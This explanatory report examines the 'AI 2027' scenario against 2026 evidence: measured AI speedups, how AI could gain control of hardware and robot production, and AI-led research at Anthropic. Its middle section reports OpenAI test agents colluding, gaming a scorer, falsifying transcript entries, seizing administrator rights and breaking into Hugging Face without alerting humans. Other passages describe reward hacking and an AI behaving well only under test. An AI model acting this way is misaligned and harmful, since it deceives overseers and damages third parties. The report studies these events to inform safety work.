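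One measurement suggests a faster pace. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to help from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, judged this to be several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figures support his judgment, since OpenBrain's overall pace doubles only with Agent-3, in March 2027. But METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3, which would put Anthropic roughly on schedule, or 3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

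The technology writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the scenario's curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that their systems handle much shorter tasks than the curve predicts, and that at 80% reliability the gap widened between June and October. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so both findings may be correct. The scenario depends on progress in both kinds of work, because its AI systems have to choose good research questions as well as write code.

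The AI 2027 team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The team now predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August. In an interview reported in Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, and the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70% on the present course.

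After METR's November report he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed with the group's new forecast. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. An estimate that moves by more than a year in a few months deserves little confidence, and the group thought it plausible that the last steps to superintelligence would go five times slower or faster than in the story.

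All these comparisons concern the pace of AI progress. An accurate forecast of benchmark scores adds little support to the forecast that a system will scheme against its makers, since AI could progress as fast as in the scenario and remain obedient. "AI 2027" describes its account of Agent-4's goals as speculation, though the account has some indirect support. During training at OpenAI, for example, models cheated the program that graded them and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. This shows that training can reward the appearance of success, as it does in the scenario, but not that a model will form lasting aims of its own and pass them on to a successor.

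There is even less evidence about merging. OpenAI's test agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but they all belonged to one company and did not have to bargain with a rival. Researchers could give systems from two companies conflicting goals in a simulated contest, offer them a secret channel, and see whether they made a deal and kept it. An agreement would show that the systems could bargain, but a refusal would be harder to interpret because they might have recognized the test. In the scenario, Agent-4 recognizes its tests, which are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaves well until they are over.

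## How AI could come to control chips, data centres and factories

In the scenario AI 2027, the AI systems kill people only after their factories are producing a million robots a month. Until then, they need people to build, power and repair the machines they run on. How far a real system could do without people would depend on its control over hardware. The four degrees of control are using rented computers, operating a data centre or a robot, designing chips, and running production that can reproduce itself. Being able to do one of these doesn't make a system able to do the others, so an AI that was excellent at designing chips would still need a factory to make them.

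### Renting computers and operating machines

Renting is the easiest way for an AI to gain the use of chips, because cloud companies let customers start a server with a few lines of code. An AI agent with an account and a means of payment can do this in seconds. People still open the accounts, pay the bills and own the data centres. An agent that obtained money and a false identity could open an account and pay the bills itself, but the cloud company could cut it off as soon as it noticed. Copies of the agent spread across many companies' machines would be harder to remove, since each company would have to find the copies on its own machines.

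Operating a data centre also requires physical work. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is testing robots that plug in network cables and press the power buttons of servers, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that two of them have worked on cables in Iowa for about a year under human supervision, and that Meta is testing another machine in Ohio that reseats loose components. One worker there feared that robots could replace 80% of the technicians, while others complained that the machines spend too long charging. In Utah, robot dogs patrol a data centre and alert staff to overheating equipment, which people then repair. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* describes the use of these dogs as a growing business.

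Data centres already need few people to run them. Information Age cites an estimate that an AI data centre typically employs between 15 and 300 people. Meta's $50 billion site in Louisiana should have 1,000 permanent jobs, after 7,500 during construction. An AI system would have to win over or replace only a few people to keep a site running, but those people could also switch it off. Even winning over the staff of every existing data centre would not give it the workforce to build another.

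### Chips that AI helps to design

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, which software turns into an arrangement of transistors. Different code can describe circuits that behave identically but take up less space or use less power. In a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had rewritten such code for AMD, a maker of the graphics chips (GPUs) that run most AI. The table lists the post's main claims, including those about Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip.

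| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 13% less circuit area in one calculating unit of Jalapeño and 10% less in another | The team's estimate. OpenAI adds that the changes worked in the manufactured chip |
| Up to 14% better power, performance and area on AMD's flagship GPU design | The model used design software from the company Synopsys to measure the gains and confirm that each circuit behaved as before. AMD put some changes into a design that it sent for manufacturing |
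| Gains of less than 10% on parts of AMD's next flagship processor | AMD verified them |
| About a year of progress in under five months | OpenAI's own comparison, for which it gives no method |

There is good evidence that the new circuits work. A faulty circuit in a finished chip would cost AMD a lot of money, so it had every reason to check them, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* reports that its chief executive, Lisa Su, publicly called the results fantastic. But none of those who checked the circuits were independent. Synopsys is helping OpenAI to train a chip-design model, and OpenAI (2025) announced that AMD had given it a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, which depends partly on AMD's share price reaching certain targets.

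The 14% figure is the best result for individual blocks of circuitry. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* makes clear that the whole GPU will not compute 14% faster. If a block occupies a fifth of a chip and shrinks by 14%, the chip shrinks by less than 3%. OpenAI did not disclose which models it used on AMD's designs, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* adds that they may have been specially adapted.

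OpenAI also tested five models on two small open-source processors. In one version of the task, the models improved the existing code. In the other, they designed the processor from scratch to written requirements. A design that failed a correctness check scored zero. All five models scored higher when they started from scratch, but OpenAI acknowledges that they were free to leave out features that did little for speed in the test. A company whose customers need those features couldn't leave them out, so the result is limited evidence that AI could design whole chips.

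Better chips run more AI, which can then help improve the next chip, a feedback loop like the one in software. But this loop is slow, as OpenAI's Jalapeño chip shows. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from design to production in nine months with the help of its models. According to ServeTheHome (2026), those months run from the first circuit code to "tape-out", when the finished design goes to the manufacturer. Peddie dates the start of the project to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025. Samples were doing real work by June 2026, and OpenAI expected to install small numbers around the end of the year. On that schedule, the project would take about 30 months from start to first installation. Eliminating the nine months of circuit design would still leave about 21.

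Other companies carry out most of the remaining steps. Broadcom helped to develop Jalapeño and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The chip runs finished models and is not meant for training new ones, for which OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

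### Production that reproduces itself

No factory or group of factories can yet make a complete copy of itself without people. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), two researchers at Forethought, consider what would happen if one could. An industrial explosion is ever faster growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots, factories and chips. They describe their study as a rough note and are not very confident in its numbers.

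They expect the physical loop to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. Data on physical work are scarce and expensive to gather. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. In one respect, though, the case for a self-reinforcing process is stronger in industry than in software. The software loop can fade as ideas become harder to find, but robots that build robots would multiply at a steady rate even if nobody ever improved them, as rabbits do. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss this point in a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

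The process would have three stages. In the first, AI would direct human labour. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system would watch what they do, correct them and coordinate thousands of them at once. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: a factor of 2 from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs after AI has made their old ones worthless.

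That estimate is probably too high. Some firms do better because they employ better workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts part of the gain twice. Manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce would not double even if every office worker took up manual work. Even perfectly directed workers can't get more aluminium out of a smelter than its furnaces can produce.

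In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make the parts, so the network as a whole could reproduce itself, although no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double.

- They compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing adds value each year worth about half of its buildings and machines, so if all of that value went into more buildings and machines, they would double in roughly two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
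- They ask how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do six times as much, worth $240,000. At a price of $100,000 it would earn its cost in five months. New factories, and the extra expense of building them in a hurry, raise this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it again to about one.

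Both methods assume that production can switch from one kind of output to another. But much of the value in the American figure comes from food, medicines and fuel, and a food factory can't switch to making motors. Davidson and Hadshar give a first doubling time of about a year in their main text but "a few years" in an appendix. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high, so two years is a reasonable guess for a product in similar demand.

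The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines on the scale of atoms build larger things. Small things reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, a population of fruit flies can double in days, and rats need about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. They chose flies and rats because these animals have brains, and machines would need something similar to build anything complicated. The comparison leaves out a lot, since flies eat food that other organisms have made, while a self-reproducing factory has to start from ore and sunlight. Still, it shows that no law of physics forbids fast reproduction, though no one knows how to build such machines.

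### From a million robots to a billion

A million robots that double in number every year become 1,024 million in ten years. Growth is faster if robots get cheaper to make. When the cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Judging from past industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. For the economy as a whole, the figure has been about three doublings, and at that rate each doubling takes about 20% less time than the last.

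The table applies this to the million robots, with a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doublings before the cost halves | Each doubling is shorter by | Time to reach a billion | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 0% | 120 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 13% | 70 months | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 20% | 54 months | 7 weeks |
| 1 | 50% | 24 months | 17 hours |

Most of the robots are built near the end of the 54 months. It takes 40 months to reach 32 million robots, and only about 13 more to reach a billion. For about the first three years, a government might see nothing worse than a booming industry.

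The result also depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes three years, a billion robots are more than 13 years away. The curve is another hyperbola, which would reach infinity after 60 months, but Ord's minimum generation time applies even more strongly to factories than to software. If no doubling could take less than six months, because building and equipping a plant takes that long, the thousandfold growth in the 20% case would take about 71 months instead of 54.

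### The robots of 2026

Actual robots multiply far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots are in use, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years and would take eighty years to grow a thousandfold. IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) shows that yearly installations took about a decade to double, reaching 542,000 in 2024. They passed 600,000 in 2025. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Some already assemble other robots, for instance at the Japanese manufacturer Yaskawa, but they use parts from many other factories. Worldwide, manufacturing has one industrial robot for every 66 workers. South Korea has the highest proportion, with one for every nine.

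Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year before, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Another 16,000 followed in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted only 19,100 for the first half-year. It expects about 60,000 for the whole of 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, they will total about 1.1 million from 2026 to 2030. The million robots at the start of the example would then exist around 2030, if humanoids are the relevant kind of robot.

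On that forecast, robot shipments would double about every 16 months, close to the pace Davidson and Hadshar imagine. But people would be building the robots, as they built smartphones, and growth could stop when demand ran out. Most of the recent growth comes from robots that greet and guide visitors. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 of them in one Chinese chain of theme parks by the end of 2026. Its factory models load machines and assemble parts at a few electronics suppliers, but Counterpoint still classes most factory and warehouse use as trials. Smart Analytics Global found that over 70% of shipments go to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that may include robots in shops.

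IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* points out that a humanoid has to match ordinary automation in speed, energy use and maintenance cost to be worth using on a production line. Industry insiders in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) warned that large-scale production is not the same as steady commercial use. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September, which shows it can make them in quantity, but a robot that could do most of the work in AgiBot's own factory would be much stronger evidence for an industrial explosion.

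### What could slow the growth

Chip plants are among the slowest things to build, and one for the most advanced chips usually takes several years. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. The 54-month example would leave time for one or two generations of such plants. Existing plants already make chips for over a billion smartphones a year, so the robots' own processors may not be hard to supply. The AI systems directing the robots would be harder to supply, because they need the most advanced chips and a special fast memory that only three companies make in quantity. Making more chips would add little computing power without more of this memory.

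Electricity is already scarce where AI companies want it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI designed Jalapeño to do as much work as possible per watt because it is short of power for its data centres, not money or floor space. A planned site in Queensland, with Anthropic as its main tenant, needs new power stations with a combined capacity equal to a quarter of the state's present total. Running robots might take relatively little electricity. If each used 100 watts, as a human body does, a billion would use 100 gigawatts, about 3% of the world's average electricity output. Making them quickly would be harder. A solar panel takes between several months and two years to generate the energy used to make it, so an industry that ran only on its own panels would need better panels or another source of power to double faster than that.

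Davidson and Hadshar doubt that minerals would stop the process. They argue that shortages have never capped the growth of the whole economy, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. They also note that the human body is a capable machine made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This is a good argument about what is eventually possible, but it doesn't show that enough minerals would be available in any particular year. Suppose each robot weighs 60 kilograms, including 2 kilograms of rare-earth magnets in its motors. A billion robots would weigh 60 million tonnes, a small fraction of one year's steel production. Their magnets would weigh 2 million tonnes, several years' worldwide output, and the last doubling in the example would require half of those magnets within seven weeks. A new mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to production. Designers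 could use motors without such magnets, but they would have to develop and test them first.

Greater intelligence can only partly shorten the time that testing takes. Seven months passed between Jalapeño's tape-out and the first reports of samples doing real work. An AI system can simulate a robot's joint in minutes, but learning how the joint wears out requires running a real one for months. Davidson and Hadshar accept that some kinds of research might not speed up until the industrial explosion has supplied more laboratories and equipment.

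Building a factory also requires permission. Landowners, planning authorities and electricity companies can all delay construction, and in Australia some of the public already opposes data centres as "energy vampires". Governments can also encourage construction. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to its industry, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), and Chinese factories already have about 2 million industrial robots. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage at this stage even if they had lost the race to build the best AI. They also ask whether one country could outgrow all the others combined. If a country with a quarter of the world's output doubled it every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would pass the rest combined in less than two years. A government that feared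 another country would grow this fast might stop seeking its own citizens' permission to build.

None of these limits rules out rapid growth, but together they make a billion robots in 54 months look very unlikely with roughly present technology, because chip plants, mines and power stations would all have to speed up along with robot production. The objections are weaker if the number of robots doubles every two or three years, which would still be several times faster than the growth in industrial robots today.

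### Directing people before robots suffice

An AI system might gain physical power well before better robots exist, because it could direct people. Davidson and Hadshar put this stage first because it requires only better thinking. Warehouse workers and delivery drivers already take many of their instructions from software. A system with money could order parts, rent land and hire builders through ordinary contracts, and the people doing the work would not need to know what it was for or that an AI had planned it.

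An obvious objection is that such a system would depend on thousands of workers, suppliers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. They could strike, cut the power, or carry out their instructions badly, which would be hard to prevent when supervising them through a phone screen. Turning them against the system would therefore put it at risk.

The strength of this protection depends on what the system needs from people. It is strong if they must keep a secret. As with Drexler's independent checkers, among a thousand people at least one would probably report something wrong, and one report could be enough to start an investigation. The protection is much weaker if the system needs only their labour, because someone who refuses to lay a cable can be replaced by the next applicant. Many people would have to refuse together to stop the work, and they would need a reason to do so. They might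 have one in a takeover. In a handover, the factory's owners have chosen to let AI run it and the workers are paid on time, so the workers have no wrongdoing to report and less reason to refuse.

People would also lose this power as robots took over more of the work, though perhaps not steadily. While robots can do most but not all jobs, the few people who do the rest are unusually hard to replace. If a chip plant runs itself except for one repair that only six technicians can do, it will stop if all six stay at home.

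## July 2026: test agents that joined in an attack on Hugging Face

AI agents could in principle refuse to take part in wrongdoing or report it, as workers can. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing had the opportunity to do so. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and none of the agents alerted a human.

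OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both dated 26 August, describe what happened. For METR's investigation, two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote out before acting. METR inferred the agents' beliefs and aims from that reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed with METR on seven questions for it to answer, and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but did not otherwise pay it.

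### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The agents were told that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full ability. It started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets for several days of work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

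Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent given an impossible task could only give up or cheat, and the research model rarely gave up.

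### How the agents found one another

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages, and it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

Within an hour of the first message, an agent had suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

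The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began to divide up the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Some groups tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to alter the record of their own actions or tamper with the scoring.

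The agents also developed rules for working together. They could put work on hold or veto a risky step, and they set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The agents often seemed to follow these rules sensibly, but coordination sometimes broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto its plan, then went ahead because nobody had replied.

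Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might end their runs. One reluctant agent was told that its experiment would save hundreds of others, and it reasoned that the benefit to the group outweighed its own loss. These experiments produced information that no agent could have obtained alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scoring works, but it could arrange for the others to receive information about the scoring afterwards.

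### The attack and its discovery

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs, with clues about the scoring. They got in by combining login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet with flaws in several pieces of software. On 11 July, after one agent showed that an attack was possible, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

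The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its internal systems. The investigation found Hugging Face credentials, but when OpenAI reported them, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The programmer Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public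 on 21 July.

There had been earlier warnings. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package store asking others for a missing file. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled incidents did not realise how important the messages were.

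After discovering the cause, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, and further pauses in training followed. It also expanded a system in which AI monitors read other models' reasoning and actions, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. The claim is plausible because these agents wrote openly about cheating. A monitor would have had much less evidence if they had reasoned in a form that people can't read, as Agent-3 does in AI 2027.

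### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. They already knew how to work out the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. In July the agents had seemed to want to steal the answers, an explanation that Fortune (2026) reported along with a Hugging Face employee's remark that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

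METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
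| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was studying the agents, had also taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted their point of view uncritically. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Most agents had both motives, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, but METR's better explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept going.

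Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset from a hacked account, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But these scruples rarely stopped the hacking. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

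METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting people and found between three and six, none of which did so. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the cheating, the chance of no reports would be about six in a million. The agents must therefore have been much less likely than that to report it, or very similar in their behaviour, and probably both, since nearly all of them ran on the same model. This is evidence against Drexler's idea that AI services could expose one another's plots, but not a full test of it, because he recommended training the services differently and rewarding them for reporting. These agents had no obvious way to report anything, and some treated the message board as the authority to turn to.

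### What kind of cooperation this was

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is when agents want the same thing but fail to work together, conflict is when their goals clash, and collusion is when they cooperate but people don't want them to. The Hugging Face attack was mostly collusion, with some miscoordination when agents ignored holds or overwrote one another's work.

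*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, argued that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. The agents on the message board partly fit this description. METR thinks the group achieved some things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. But METR didn't test this by giving one agent the same total budget, and it found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped. The agents also didn't have very different skills. They divided the work according to their tasks, their remaining budgets and what they had already found out.

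The agents cooperated across separate tests without being asked to, and their training had prepared them for it. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. It later found that some had also learned to use improvised channels, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Different training might therefore reduce the behaviour.

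The incident is weaker evidence for a merger like the one in AI 2027, because these agents were all trying to pass the same test and the group had no evident purpose beyond that. Activity on the board fell steeply when many of the runs ended, but later agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing method. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package store. One group's work can therefore help the next even if no agent has a long-term plan.

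The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers to run their models, although they used hacked machines elsewhere to reach the internet and store files. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

It is harder to judge whether the agents wanted power. They collected credentials and administrator rights, as Omohundro's argument about useful resources would predict for almost any goal. But some ended their own runs to help the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. The evidence is more consistent with agents wanting access because it might help them pass the test than with agents wanting power for its own sake.

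Their attempts to falsify records are more worrying for human control. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that misrepresented what an agent had done. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments meant to deceive the automated scorer, with only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, so both can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records. Even entries meant to deceive the scorer could mislead people investigating an incident, who have to rely on such records.

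### A badly designed test or a warning

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario", and there is a good case for blaming the test. It gave persistent models impossible tasks, plenty of time and a shared service they could communicate through, and it switched off the usual safeguards. In later experiments, the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software its customers get. OpenAI also found that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The attack would probably not have happened if the test had been properly isolated and its tasks had been solvable.

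A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would turn 700 attackers into seven, and a single agent started the message board. Seven agents might never have found one another, though, so the attack might not have grown. The evidence for the reduction is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own experiments.

The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent could not open the online documents it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, so it tried to break through the limits on its internet access. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding. Missing files and broken tools are common in ordinary work, so better hacking tests would not remove the problem.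 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks.

People who see the attack as a warning stress that a leading AI company lost control of its own systems without noticing. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case in which AI systems escaped a company's control and did something that would have been a serious felony if a person had done it. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, Mowshowitz wrote that readers would have dismissed a story with the same events as "too on the nose".

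The faults in the test explain why the attack happened when it did, but the agents' willingness to join it is more concerning. It is still unclear how far that willingness extends, since METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Researchers could repeat the test with solvable tasks, or give the agents a clear way to report cheating, and see how many still joined. METR could not try this with the research model because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from use after the attack.

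## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also use agents like these to develop new AI models, so people can now study recursive self-improvement with company data as well as equations. How much control people keep depends on what the agents do. An AI system assists when a researcher picks each task and checks the result. It leads under supervision when it plans and carries out a whole research project while people watch and can step in. It works alone when it takes research from idea to finished model without needing anyone's approval along the way.

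By late 2026 both companies reported that AI was assisting a great deal with their AI research, and Anthropic reported that AI was leading a growing amount of it under supervision. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement but might be able to soon.

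### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. By November the company put the figure at 90%, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). This share is a poor measure of progress. If an engineer writes as much code as before and Claude adds nine times that amount, Claude's share is 90% even if most of the added code achieves little.

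In September Anthropic published a more informative figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, as the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is too high if Claude tends to overrate its own work. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since researchers may hand over the routine parts first.

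### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It invited METR to investigate this claim, and METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October.

They had far more access than outsiders usually get. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of how its algorithms had improved, and figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with the two researchers METR considers the best informed at Anthropic on measuring the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

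METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks, and without certain models. According to Rodriguez, almost every version gave a factor of about two.

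Including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had earlier given a factor of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

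METR also gives a wider range, which news reports sometimes confuse with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in how fast the scores rose. METR judges that the models are really improving at well-specified tasks at "around twice" the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, though most of those who worked on the project came to believe the rate had doubled. They had reason to find this surprising, because research usually gets harder and depends on a growing supply of chips.

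Readers can check only part of this. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on the removed passages. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

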